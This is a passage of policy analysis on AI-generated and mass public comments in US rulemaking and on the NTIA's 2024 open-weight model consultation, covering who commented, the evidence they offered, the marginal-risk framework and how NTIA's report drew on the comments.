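The fake comments of 2017 could be detected because they were repetitive. Farrell and Schneier warned in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021) that artificial intelligence would remove this weakness. Max Weiss, then a Harvard undergraduate, had already shown how in 2019, when he used a language model to write about a thousand comments on Idaho's plan to change its Medicaid programme and submitted them to the federal government. They made up more than half of all the comments it received on the plan. When Weiss asked people to identify the generated comments, they did no better than chance. He then withdrew the comments.

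Weiss's model was primitive by the standards of 2026. A current one can write a different letter for every supporter, in a different voice, for a fraction of a cent, so it is hard to say what share of the comments in the dockets of 2025 and 2026 came from language models. For their 2026 study of AI dockets, Tran and colleagues removed campaign letters by looking for exact and near duplicates. That works for templates, but letters that a model wrote individually could go undetected. Kao's method of grouping comments by meaning would catch more of them, but it cannot distinguish a thousand machine-written letters that make the same argument from letters by a thousand people who happen to agree. Figures for mass comments in recent dockets are therefore best read as minimums.

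For an agency that reasons as the FCC did, authorship hardly matters, since an objection to a rule is equally sound whether a lawyer or a language model drafted it. Many people will also use a chatbot to express a view they really hold. Testimony is more of a problem, because the Montana comment is useful only if somebody in Lolo really has that connection, and a model can invent any number of plausible rural customers. Singel criticised the FCC for not even sending a confirmation message to the address on each comment. That check would have exposed many of the 2017 fakes, which used other people's details, but it would not catch a real person who signs an invented story.

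Language models also blur the difference between mass and detailed comments. Until recently, a long filing with legal citations showed that someone had paid for expertise. Now a small organisation can produce one for little money, which may help it find and contest the clause that matters. A campaign with nothing to add can do the same, and officials would have to check its citations before dismissing it. Wagner's worry about agencies being overwhelmed with information originally concerned companies that could afford to supply it, but language models could let anyone cause the same problem.

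### Whether numbers should count

The usual legal view is that rulemaking is not a referendum. In *Mass Comments’ Opportunity Costs* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), the law professor Michael Herz argues that 50,000 identical submissions are in most cases no different from one submission with the same content. Herz accepts that preferences can be relevant to policy but thinks counting comments is a terrible way to measure them. The net neutrality docket supports this, and would even without the fraud, because people who hear about a docket from an advocacy group are not a representative sample of the public. Herz also thinks mass comments can hurt the commenters, because someone with a useful experience to report may sign a form letter instead, and the agency never learns of it.

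On the other side, the law professor Nina Mendelson defends comments that state a preference on a question of value. Balla and colleagues retell her example of a National Park Service proposal to open some waters to jet skis. Thousands of people objected, but Mendelson writes that the agency "never engaged at all" with the overwhelming opposition to any access when it announced its final rule. The objections were relevant even where they contained no data, because how much noise park visitors should put up with depends partly on what people want from parks.

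The Center for Progressive Reform essay adds that individual comments usually give reasons and should not be dismissed for borrowed wording, since companies pay professionals to draft theirs. It also argues that elections do not already take care of public preferences, because candidates cannot anticipate every issue that will come before an agency and few regulations become prominent enough for voters to judge a president by them.

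The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Herz concedes that preferences can matter, and an agency could do what Mendelson wants by answering the objections to jet skis without reporting how many people made them. They still disagree about whether the number of objectors adds anything once the agency has answered the argument. It can when the intensity of feeling bears on the decision, as it might for a park, and when the agency has no better measure. But an agency can commission a poll to learn what the public thinks, and polls are harder to flood, so some scholars have proposed adding them to the comment process.

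The statute also limits how an agency may use commenters' preferences. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, responding to several comment campaigns, acknowledged that a rough count of comments for and against might indicate public interest in a topic, but said the law required it to decide on the facts and the law in the record. That limit does not apply to officials who have only requested comment, so they could largely choose how to treat the comments that individuals sent to NTIA in 2024 and that artists submitted on the 2025 AI Action Plan.

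Lay commenters know a good deal about how they use open-weight models and what they would lose under a restriction, though they are poorly placed to estimate whether a model makes a cyberattack easier. Officials have few other ways of learning about these uses and losses. A few dozen specific accounts from clinics, schools and hobbyists could change an agency's estimate of what a restriction would take away, while a thousand copies of a letter demanding that models stay open would mostly show that someone had organized a campaign.

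## The 2024 NTIA docket: who commented and what evidence they gave

NTIA's 2024 consultation on open weights received 332 written comments (NTIA, 2024). Aaronson (2025) removed duplicates for *Talking to a Brick Wall*, a study for the Canadian think tank CIGI, and 326 remained. The consultation drew no campaigns on the scale of those that filled the net neutrality docket. Officials could read every comment, so the docket is a fair test of the optimistic view that detailed submissions give an agency information it would otherwise lack.

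### What NTIA asked

Section 4.6 of President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required the consultation with companies, academics, civil society and others. It covered dual-use foundation models as the order defined them, though NTIA told commenters that it was also interested in models outside that definition.

Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA, announced the inquiry on 13 December 2023 in a speech to the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group that later submitted its own comment. NTIA published its notice on 26 February 2024 and took comments until 27 March. People who had followed the speech had fifteen weeks to prepare, while those who first learned of the inquiry from the notice had thirty days. The US Chamber of Commerce joined other associations in asking for an extension, and Richards (2024), writing for the Chamber, later complained about the short period. Thirty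 days is usually too short to design and run an experiment, so NTIA could expect mainly evidence that commenters already had.

The notice contained nine questions, or 52 counting their parts. Commenters could in principle have answered some with measurements, such as how long an open model takes to match a newly deployed closed one, whether anyone can regain control of weights after release and at what cost, and whether the amount of computation used in training would remain a useful sign of risk. Others required judgement, such as how to balance innovation against security, or whether some people should not have access to open models at all. Commenters did not have to answer every question, and Aaronson found that most concentrated on one or two. Databricks, a data-processing company, was one of the few that answered them all.

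### Who answered

Aaronson sorted the 326 comments by how their senders described themselves.

| Sender | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 74% |
| Firms | 30 | 9% |
| Think tanks, university groups and research institutions | 25 | 8% |
| Non-profits and charities | 17 | 5% |
| Business or trade associations | 9 | 3% |
| Other | 4 | 1% |

The 241 individuals were not a cross-section of the public. Many had a direct stake, as engineers, artists or employees of AI companies, and Aaronson found very few who wrote simply as consumers. About a third (81) were anonymous, although some of these gave their initials or profession. Many of the anonymous commenters strongly supported open models. A few people sent tweets or artwork. NTIA may be partly responsible for the narrow range of commenters. Aaronson found no sign of outreach beyond Davidson's speeches, though she allows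 that NTIA may have done more than it published.

Whether industry dominated the docket depends on whether comments from individuals are counted. Firms and trade associations sent 39 of the 326 comments, or 12 percent, a much smaller share than in the environmental rulemakings that political scientists have studied. Excluding individuals, they sent 39 of 85, or 46 percent.

Counting pages would probably give organisations an even larger share. In the Hyperdimensional newsletter post *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, the policy writer Dean Ball put the docket at well over 1,000 pages and more than half a million words, or roughly 1,500 words a comment. Meta (2024) alone sent more than 47 pages. Ball did not break the total down by type of sender, so industry's exact share of the pages is unknown.

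A third way to count is by who stood behind each comment. SIIA's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024) was one comment from a software trade association with about 375 member companies. Meta and IBM each commented, and so did the AI Alliance, a group of more than 80 members that the two companies had founded together. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub both commented. A large company can therefore put its view into the docket several times, but so can advocates. The Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, sent its own comment and also joined 46 other organisations and academics in a letter to the Secretary of Commerce. Industry had a large presence among the organisations but a small one among the comments, so a figure for "industry's share" means little without the counting method.

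### How opinion divided

To find out which way the 332 comments leaned, Ball gave them all to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in one prompt and to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in instalments. Both models estimated that about 80 percent broadly favoured open models. Ball's own impression was nearer 70 percent, and he had no time to check the estimates by hand. When a model reads half a million words and reports one percentage, that figure may be more of a guess than a count. Classifying each comment separately and checking a sample, as Fan and Yao later did with comments to the EPA, would have been safer. Still, the majority was so large that a better count would probably not have reversed the result.

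Commenters in the majority wanted quite different things. Ball notes that many supporters of openness thought developers should keep their most advanced models closed at first and release them, or similar ones, after a delay. Others wanted open release with "appropriate safeguards", which Ball considered an evasion because a developer cannot enforce safeguards on a model that other people run on their own computers. Nearly all the organisations that favoured banning or severely restricting open models were non-profits concerned with AI safety. Supporters of openness ranged from the American Civil Liberties Union to the National Association of Manufacturers.

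Ball also wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not support restrictions, which oversimplifies at least Google's position. In its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), Google argued for "a strong presumption against" publishing the weights of a class of future models. It suggested that developers might first have to offer their most capable models through controlled services for an extended period without major safety incidents. Google's comment could reasonably be counted as either for or against restrictions.

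Readers who relied on digests of the docket would mostly have seen one side of it. Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarised 31 submissions from non-profits and companies. The Initiative, which promotes open-source software and had submitted its own comment, left out both safety groups discussed below, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for AI Policy. It also put the total at 362 comments, thirty more than NTIA did.

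By contrast, 47 percent of the 1,128 people in a YouGov survey opposed open-sourcing powerful models, according to Aaronson, while 23 percent were in favour and 30 percent had no answer. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that favours stricter regulation of AI, published the survey in September 2023.

AIPI's wording probably helped the opponents. AIPI explained that anyone can use and alter an open-source model, then gave respondents an argument for each side. It said supporters think public access spreads the benefits of AI among the masses instead of leaving them with a few entities, while opponents think bad actors could use the models to build biological weapons and spread propaganda. Most people will find a biological weapon easier to picture than a wider distribution of benefits. AIPI also asked only about "powerful" models, which invited respondents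 to imagine models more dangerous than those that existed at the time.

Even so, a 24-point gap is large, and YouGov's respondents, unlike the docket's commenters, had not chosen to write to a government agency about model weights. The two results may not conflict. A person could tell YouGov that powerful models should stay closed and also think that existing open models do more good than harm, which was roughly Google's position. To learn what the public thought, officials would have needed a poll with several wordings, which neither the docket nor AIPI provided.

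### What the developers brought

Closed laboratories have records of how people misuse their services, which nobody outside can collect. OpenAI (2024) told NTIA that it had recently worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in their operations. OpenAI argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware, and the company would never have seen them. This is first-hand evidence of what developers give up when they release weights, but OpenAI gave no figures on how much the models had helped the hackers or how far the disruption set them back. NTIA could conclude that control over a model lets its developer act against misuse, though it would still have had to guess how much harm such action prevents.

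OpenAI also explained why it published GPT-2's full weights in 2019 but kept GPT-3's private the next year. It had released GPT-2 in stages and seen no significant misuse. It said it withheld GPT-3's weights partly because selling access paid for research and partly because it could change the terms of access if people found harmful uses. OpenAI asked that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more assess them for catastrophic risks before release, whether open or closed. It wanted no such assessments for cheaper models, where the cost might discourage small developers. The comment as a whole suited a company that sells access to closed models. OpenAI already had an assessment procedure, so the proposal would have required little new work from it, while a rival planning to give away a model that expensive would have faced a new requirement.

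Google sells access to its most capable Gemini models and gives away smaller ones called Gemma. Its comment lists six ways open release adds to risk. The developer cannot withdraw the model, and people can retrain it for harmful purposes. Tampered or faulty models can pass their defects on to whatever others build with them. A closed service can apply one filter for all users, which is much harder once copies are on many platforms. Some abilities may be discovered only after release, and developers may each overlook the combined effect of many models in use at once.

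Google supported most of this with published research and general reasoning. Its first-hand evidence concerned Gemma, which it had adversarially retrained before release to see how badly the model could behave. Google described this method and its conclusion that the benefits significantly outweighed the risks, but that account gave no measurements that NTIA could have checked. Google's recommendations fitted its business. A presumption against releasing the most advanced models would not have affected Gemma. Google also proposed that the company closest to a product's end use should usually be responsible for harm, and that company would normally not be Google.

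Meta had more to lose from restrictions than either, since it had built much of its AI strategy on Llama, a family of models it gives away. Meta reported that more than 350 people had tried to get harmful responses from Llama 2, on subjects from human trafficking to unqualified medical advice, and that it had also tested whether the model could help people make weapons. It told NTIA much more about the testers, who included specialists in election fraud and creative writing, than about what they found. The number of testers shows how much effort Meta made, but NTIA would have learned more from the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 carried out before and after someone retrained it.

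Meta's answer on the gap between open and closed models was weaker still. It said a general estimate was impossible, then discussed how quickly customers can put a model to use rather than how long open models take to catch up. Elsewhere it predicted that open models would match and exceed closed ones, and said there was no evidence or reason to believe otherwise. Its example was Llama 2, released in July 2023, which beat GPT-3 on many benchmarks, but GPT-3 dated from 2020 and GPT-4 was already on sale.

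Outsiders did better with that question. Withers (2024), writing for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the time open models take to match leading closed ones. Ball estimated at the time that open models took 12 to 18 months to catch up, and Raschka's figures for 2024 and 2026 show no lengthening since. Even a wrong forecast can be useful to an agency if it includes reasons the agency can check against events, as Withers's did.

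Meta's most informative comments were its concessions. Asked whether anyone can regain control of released weights, it said that a determined and capable actor could overcome every technique it knew of. It also disclosed that it had restricted access to Audiobox, its speech generator, because people might use it to impersonate others. Officials have little reason to doubt these statements, because both count against Meta's general case for open release.

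### What platforms, trade groups and advocates brought

Other businesses mostly argued from their own activity or their members' interests. Hugging Face (2024), which runs the most widely used site for sharing AI models, drew on that experience in asking for common standards and attention to safety at each stage of development. It had practical knowledge of how people publish and use models, which few officials have, but its business also depended on people continuing to publish them. GitHub (2024), the code-hosting site, was in a similar position. It wanted regulators to weigh empirical evidence of harm against the benefits, and pointed to research that open models had made possible.

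The trade associations asked for flexibility and offered less evidence. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, SIIA wanted a risk-based approach that accounted for how open a model is, and said openness had widened access to models that many organisations could not afford to build. Richards cited the Chamber of Commerce's own 2023 report on technology in small businesses. Such a report may show that small firms value technology, but not what they would lose if developers kept the weights of a few advanced models private. The Chamber stood to gain from any outcome that left its members with cheap models and no new obligations.

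The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was blunter, telling NTIA to be wary of general claims about the dangers of open models, especially from AI companies trying to protect themselves from competition. The warning has some merit, but the firm invests in AI start-ups and so has its own commercial interest in making it.

Civil society groups relied largely on other people's work. *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute* (Trivedi and Meysenburg, 2024) cited legal scholarship on open-source software, a Harvard Business School estimate that such software is worth more than $8 trillion, and recent academic work on open models. It asked the government to apply common transparency rules to every large model, open or closed. The institute sells no models, but it has campaigned for open technology for years, so its support for open models was unsurprising.

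Secondary evidence can contain mistakes. Trivedi and Meysenburg's table divides models into four grades of openness and puts Meta's LLaMA in the most open grade, which they described as including transparency about training sources. Aaronson, however, notes that Meta does not fully describe the data behind its Llama models. The error does not undermine Trivedi and Meysenburg's main argument, because they used the table to show how hard it is to classify models this way, but an official who copied the table would have had the wrong facts.

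The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which favored restriction, was concerned mainly with people losing control over AI systems more capable than themselves. MIRI (2024) said its answers would be about such systems. *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), MIRI's summary of the comment, accepts that the systems of 2024 probably did not pose catastrophic risks. MIRI argued that developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, or rule out unexpected abilities afterwards, and that nobody can reverse the release of weights. If both claims are true, a developer could publish a dangerous model by mistake and have no remedy.

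This is an argument, not a measurement, but it leads to testable questions, such as how often researchers discover important new abilities in a model months after its release. MIRI had no product at stake, but as a charity it depends on supporters who share its view of the danger, much as the Open Technology Institute depends on people who value openness.

### The marginal-risk argument

The idea that spread furthest through the docket, judging open models by their marginal risk, came from academics. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, proposed it to NTIA in a six-page comment. The 21 signatories, including researchers at Princeton, all signed in a personal capacity. Under a marginal-risk standard, an open model that explains how to pick a lock adds little risk if a video site already does so.

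The method has five steps, illustrated here with phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. The assessor first describes the threat, including who the attackers are and what a model would do for them. The assessor then records existing conditions, for example, that criminals already write such emails by hand and companies already filter them. The third step is to look for evidence that an open model makes matters worse, perhaps by sending volunteers emails written with and without one and comparing how many click. Finally, the assessor estimates how well defenders can adapt and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

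Using phishing as its example, Meta argued that language models do not necessarily add to the risk, because harm occurs only when somebody acts on an email. It also argued, citing research, that the same models are good at detecting phishing. But if a model lets one criminal write ten thousand personalized emails in an afternoon, more people may act on them, and Meta offered no comparison to show whether they would. Google treated the ability to produce harmful content at scale as one reason a more capable model is riskier.

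The academics applied the five steps to published studies in seven areas: targeted phishing, cybersecurity, disinformation, biosecurity, voice cloning, non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. In the first six, they found no persuasive evidence of marginal risk, usually because researchers had not considered what existing technology allowed or how defences would adapt. For child sexual abuse material, Thiel and colleagues had carried out a complete analysis in 2023 and found marginal risks that existing measures did not adequately address.

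The signatories also made two preliminary assessments, the closest that the submissions described here come to new analysis of the question NTIA asked. They judged the marginal risk low for models that automatically find software vulnerabilities, partly because defenders can use the same tools, and considerable for intimate imagery. The vulnerability assessment was about the models of early 2024, and a result like Epoch AI's 2026 finding about attacks on Firefox is a reason to redo it.

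The academics had a modest stake in the outcome. They explained in the comment that they need model weights for their own research, and they asked the government to fund more research on marginal risk. One signatory, Stefano Maffulli, was the executive director of the Open Source Initiative. These interests don't make their review wrong, and they reported the evidence on abuse imagery even though it weakened the case for openness.

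*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, the paper behind the comment, appeared on 27 February 2024, one day after NTIA published its notice. Meta, the Open Technology Institute and the biosecurity specialists at Johns Hopkins University all cited it. On 21 March, six days before comments closed, Davidson told an audience that his agency had "already learned" to focus on marginal risks and benefits. The academics' paper thus influenced the vocabulary of the debate more than Meta's 47-page comment did, though its effect on NTIA's report is a separate question.

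Some commenters used the phrase "marginal risk" without applying the academics' method for assessing it. The Consumer Technology Association told NTIA that open-weight models brought more benefits than marginal risks, and Databricks said the benefits substantially outweighed the marginal risks. Readers could easily take "marginal" here to mean "small". The academics used it to mean "additional", and an additional risk can be large, as they found with intimate imagery.

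The argument also leaves open who bears the burden of proof, a weakness that better studies would not remove. The academics concluded that the evidence was too limited for NTIA to make a decisive recommendation, and that any substantial requirements on developers should wait for more evidence. Meanwhile, developers go on releasing models. Ball drew the same conclusion more firmly and placed the burden of proof on advocates of restriction. By MIRI's reasoning, the burden falls on developers, because evidence that arrives after a release cannot undo it. Data on current models will not settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether restricting a harmless model is worse than releasing a harmful one.

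The baseline for comparison also shifts as models improve. If each new open model made a certain fraud 5 percent more productive than the last, every release would look acceptable beside the models already available, but after ten releases the fraud would be 63 percent more productive than at the start. Google raised a related concern when it warned that developers may neglect the cumulative effect of deployments. An assessor could avoid the problem by comparing every model with those available on a fixed date, but would then have to decide whether to restrict new models for a risk that older ones had mostly created.

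The comparison with closed models also depends on how well closed developers police their services. Meta stressed that closed weights can be stolen and that users can get around closed models' safeguards with prompts. OpenAI's case against the hackers suggests that monitoring is still of some use after safeguards fail. A study that only tests whether a closed model will answer a harmful request misses this benefit because it doesn't count account bans.

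### The evidence for restriction

The best evidence of actual harm from open models concerned sexual imagery, and it came from people who favoured openness. But it did little to support withholding weights. Stanford HAI's signatories thought it might be better to intervene downstream of the weights, for example by tracing how people use models. The executive order also defined dual-use models as having at least tens of billions of parameters, and the image generators that people were misusing were far smaller. A restriction that covered only the models in that definition would have missed the best-documented harm.

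The potential harm from biological weapons was great, but there was little data. Center for Health Security (2024), at Johns Hopkins, highlighted the first danger listed in the order, that a model could substantially help non-experts design, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The academics had found the existing biosecurity studies unpersuasive. OpenAI cited its own study of whether GPT-4 could aid the creation of biological threats, and concluded that the model posed no significant marginal risk. The company was testing its own product, but it had also told NTIA that testers should consider how malicious users might retrain a model, and said it had done some of this in the study. Even MIRI accepted that existing systems were probably not catastrophic, so the case for restriction was about future models.

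The case for leaving a margin of safety before publishing weights had two solid supports. One was that release is permanent, which no party disputed once Meta had conceded it. The other was that a model can become more capable after release. Google cited a 2023 survey by Tom Davidson and colleagues of techniques that improve a finished model, such as giving it tools or better prompts. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. They were also cheap, with fine-tuning typically costing less than 1 percent as much as the original training. A developer who tests a model thoroughly at release may therefore be testing something weaker than what people will use a year later. These two points don't establish how large the margin should be.

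Commenters who accepted this reasoning proposed different remedies. Google proposed an initial period of controlled access, and OpenAI proposed an assessment for the most expensive models. The Center for AI Policy went further in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), asking the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available and to develop better ways of forecasting when such models would arrive. Each proposal needed an agreed test for high risk, but Google said there were no agreed criteria for deciding whether a model should be open, and Meta thought it premature to require any specific measurements.

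Open-source advocates made an opposing claim that needed evidence just as much. Context Fund's *NTIA Open Weights Response* argued that open models are safer than closed ones because millions of people can inspect them and share the work of checking. The argument comes from open-source software, where outsiders can read the code and repair it. Meta made the same argument, citing dozens of bug reports and requests that had led to changes in its next models. But it acknowledged that a developer cannot patch an open model like ordinary software, so people still running the old copy do not benefit from the repair. Anthropic was still disputing the general claim in 2026. In its statement on open weights, it says it is not advocating a ban on them as a category, but it questions the assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. It argues that in biology an attacker might need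 little time and common materials while a defence takes years, and that rigorous tests before release should decide such questions.

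## What NTIA's report took from the comments

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) came out on 30 July, four months after the docket closed. The agency advised the president not to restrict open-weight models for the time being. It described its findings as "based in large part on this feedback", meaning the 332 comments, two public events and other outreach. The report's endnotes name many of the commenters NTIA drew on, so readers can check part of that description.

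### No restriction for now

NTIA assessed only marginal risks and benefits, and it found too little evidence to reach a conclusion on most of them. It wrote that no existing model, open or closed, gave people seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons more help than they could find on the internet, and that the added risk of cyberattacks was uncertain. It was more certain that open models had worsened the problem of sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. But the image generators responsible were far below the executive order's size threshold for a dual-use model. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of NTIA's examples, has 860 million parameters.

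Researchers mostly study models that have already been released, and can learn little from them about later ones. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might therefore arrive only after a dangerous model is public. MIRI had used much the same reasoning to argue for withholding weights. NTIA drew the opposite conclusion because it thought a ban would cut off the research that could supply this evidence. Instead of a ban, it recommended that the government monitor the leading closed models, since open models tend to gain the same abilities within months or years.

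This led NTIA to propose a three-part plan. The government would collect evidence through research, testing and, where the law allowed, compulsory audits. It would evaluate the evidence by comparing indicators of risk with thresholds set in advance. If a threshold was crossed, it would restrict access to models or act in some other way. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to do much of this.

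An appendix gives an example in which a model helps someone build a weapon. Officials would ask how much training the person needs and how hard the materials are to get. If the model enables someone with a specialised master's degree to make the weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, officials should consider restricting either that class of model or the materials. If the law already regulates the supplier heavily, they would not need to act. If an average adult could make the weapon despite that regulation, they should consider restricting the models. NTIA stressed that the example was only an illustration, and it left the real thresholds to specialists.

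The fact sheet NTIA (2024) released the same day was more favorable to open models than the report. It described the recommendations as "in support of" making the key components of powerful models widely available, whereas the report had said that the evidence could neither justify restrictions now nor rule them out later.

Most commenters favoured open models, so the report's conclusion broadly matched their views. It also matched what NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, had said before the comment period opened. In a December 2023 speech quoted by Aaronson, he promised recommendations that would "maximize the value of open source AI tools while minimizing the harms". The match is therefore weak evidence that the comments caused the conclusion, though they may still have influenced the reasoning and the details.

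### Whom NTIA cited

NTIA's report has 286 endnotes. Of the first 176, which run from the introduction to the middle of the chapter on competition, 33 cite comments from the docket. These 33 notes name 45 commenters, but the Center for a New American Security and Caleb Withers probably refer to the same submission, which leaves 44. These counts exclude the other 110 notes, which cover the rest of the report, including its recommendations, so the totals for the whole report may be higher.

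The 44 commenters cited are 12 firms, 10 business associations, 11 civil society groups, 9 universities, think tanks and research groups, and 2 individuals. Businesses and their associations make up half of the 44 and sent 46 percent of the comments from organisations, so the notes give little sign that NTIA preferred business to other organised groups. Individuals sent 241 of the 326 distinct comments, but NTIA named only two individuals.

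Companies that sent longer comments were not cited more often. NTIA cited Meta's 47-page comment in two notes, Google's in two and OpenAI's in one. It cited a joint submission from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for American Progress and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights in five notes, more than any other. This pattern does not fit Wagner's account of information capture, although citations are only a rough measure of influence.

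The civil rights groups had the most effect on the report's discussion of markets. In the chapter *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, NTIA warned that open weights might create an impression of competition while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff. It cited the groups' point that nothing obliges the big cloud companies to host open models that compete with their own. It also quoted Mozilla, which supports openness, on large firms that profit from open-source work without reinvesting in the communities that produce it. Mozilla credited this argument to a 2023 paper by Widder, West and Whittaker, which NTIA also cited directly. Officials may have learned of the paper from Mozilla's comment, or they may already have known it.

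NTIA based findings on a few of the comments it cited. In a passage about rival countries, for example, it stated that leading laboratories had built models on the design of Meta's Llama 2. For that statement, it relied entirely on the Center for a New American Security's comment about Chinese companies.

A comment from the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins is probably the best evidence in the report that a commenter told officials something new. It described Evo, a model for working with DNA that came out the day after NTIA published its notice. Less than a month later, someone had retrained Evo on data about the protein shells of viruses that infect humans. Evo has 7 billion parameters, fewer than the executive order's threshold. NTIA said that officials should consider capable biological models of any size alongside dual-use models, and it later used Evo to show why a definition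 based on parameters was inadequate. Officials might still have learned of Evo from its developer's announcement, which they also cited.

NTIA used evidence from OpenAI's comment against the company's argument. OpenAI had described how its control of closed models let it disrupt state-backed hackers. NTIA repeated the account, then observed that the hackers had been using closed models, which suggested that adversaries might use them even when open ones were available.

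Some other citations fit poorly with the claims they are attached to. To support a sentence about open weights helping regulators and researchers oversee AI, NTIA quoted an individual's warning that people can easily remove the safeguards from open models. For the benefits of open weights in health care, it quoted a passage about a shortage of care workers that does not mention open weights. Love found that federal agencies often cite comments without changing a rule, which is a reason to read these citations cautiously, although NTIA had no rule to defend in court.

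MIRI does not appear in these notes. Its comment was about people losing control of AI systems, a subject NTIA addressed in a footnote. NTIA called the risk "as-yet speculative", cited a think tank's explainer and an academic survey, and said it could not yet discuss it in greater depth. MIRI was writing mainly about later systems, so the disagreement was about whether to plan for them. NTIA did not mention in the footnote that a commenter had made that case in detail.

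### Tracing three ideas

The idea of a "gradient of openness" predated the docket. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face had published a paper on gradients of AI release in 2023, and NTIA's own notice described openness as a gradient. NTIA cited eight commenters who then repeated the point, including Google, Intel, the software association SIIA and the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. On 21 March 2024, with the docket still open, Davidson said the agency had been "encouraged to hear" that open and closed were not a binary choice, though officials had said so themselves a month earlier. The comments gave officials some reassurance that groups with very different aims accepted the idea.

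Marginal risk has a more mixed history. The government introduced the comparison between open and closed models by asking for it in the notice. The method for assessing marginal risk came from an academic paper that was published a day after the notice and formed the basis of Stanford HAI's comment. Davidson listed marginal risk among NTIA's lessons in the same March speech, before NTIA had received some of the statements of agreement it later cited. The joint letter from civil society groups is dated 25 March, and Databricks' comment 27 March.

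NTIA wrote that commenters "generally agreed" with using marginal risk and quoted 17 of them in a single note. This is the closest it came to summarising opinion in the docket. The 17 include Databricks, which had used the term without applying the method. NTIA cited the academic paper in nine of the first 176 notes, more often than it cited any comment. The academics clearly influenced the report, but their influence may have been mainly through the paper, which they could have published without a docket.

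NTIA expanded the academics' definition of marginal risk. It kept their comparisons with closed models and older technology, and added comparisons with smaller AI models and with open models already in circulation. Under NTIA's test, an open model that writes convincing phishing emails poses a marginal risk only if closed models, smaller AI models and ordinary software do not pose the same risk to the same degree. The comparison with existing open models applies when officials are deciding whether to restrict future models.

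The comparison with smaller models resembles a request from the Center for Democracy & Technology, which asked officials to consider smaller models with similar risks because their spread would be much harder to control. This request may have changed the text, although the executive order's size threshold could have led officials to the same comparison.

The comparison with models already in circulation raises the problem of a shifting baseline again. NTIA partly recognised this, writing that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another, but it did not propose measuring from a fixed date.

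NTIA had asked how long open models take to match closed ones, and it received conflicting answers. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Stability AI reported lags of about eight and ten months for models that matched GPT-3.5, compared with 28 months for an earlier pair of closed and open models. Meta said that nobody could give a general estimate, and the research group EleutherAI said that the lag was hard to predict because open models depended on a few wealthy funders. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, suggested asking the developers directly but acknowledged that they might not want to answer.

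NTIA wrote "within months or years" in the text and put these conflicting estimates in a note without choosing between them. It also repeated a mistake in Stability AI's earlier pair, which treated GPT-2 as a closed model although OpenAI had published its full weights in 2019.

NTIA recommended that the government measure the lag between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open one. It called this interval, during which officials can respond, the "policymaking runway". The comments had shown officials that they lacked a reliable figure for the lag, though people outside government could not supply one either. The comments' influence here was modest, but it led to one of the report's more practical recommendations.

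### Aaronson's verdict

Aaronson thought the consultation failed as a dialogue. She wrote that the report barely referred to the comments and did not show how they had influenced its recommendations. She also thought NTIA had done too little outreach. When she tried to ask NTIA about these problems, the official named in the notice as a contact replied in August 2024 that he was going on holiday, then did not answer her follow-up messages. In September she wrote to Davidson, who replied at once and had his staff arrange a conversation for 4 October. When she asked on 2 October to interview the staff about the consultation, NTIA cancelled the conversation.

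Aaronson measured NTIA against a scale from IAP2, an international association for people who run public consultations. The scale has five levels, arranged by how much influence the public has:

- **Inform**: the agency gives people balanced information about the problem and the options.
- **Consult**: it asks for their reactions to its analysis, options or decisions.
- **Involve**: it works with them throughout, so that the options reflect their concerns.
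- **Collaborate**: it develops the options and identifies the preferred one in partnership with them.
- **Empower**: it leaves the final decision to them, as in a binding referendum.

Aaronson concluded that NTIA had informed and consulted people but had done little at the higher levels of the public participation scale. The executive order made that result likely because it directed the agency to solicit feedback and then write the report. The scale still supports some criticism of NTIA, because under it an agency that consults people should tell them how their input affected the decision. But NTIA had not promised to do so, and because it had issued only a request for comment, it had no legal duty to reply.

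Aaronson's claim that the report contained no details of the public response is too strong. NTIA quoted dozens of comments, some at length, but in endnotes that few readers will open. Aaronson says that her study concentrated less on the comments than on how the agency obtained and used them, which may be why she gave the notes little weight. NTIA named roughly half of the organisations that had written, which is respectable for an agency with no duty to answer significant objections. The EPA, which had that duty, mentioned 79 percent of the organisations' comments in the rulemakings that Balla and colleagues studied.

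Aaronson is right about the body of the report. NTIA mentioned commenters there only a handful of times, did not say how many supported or opposed restrictions, and did not explain its view of particular proposals, such as Google's presumption against releasing a class of future models. Individuals who commented could not tell from the report whether anyone had read their comments. This may matter little for gathering technical evidence, but it matters more for building public trust in how governments handle AI, which Aaronson sees as a purpose of consultation.

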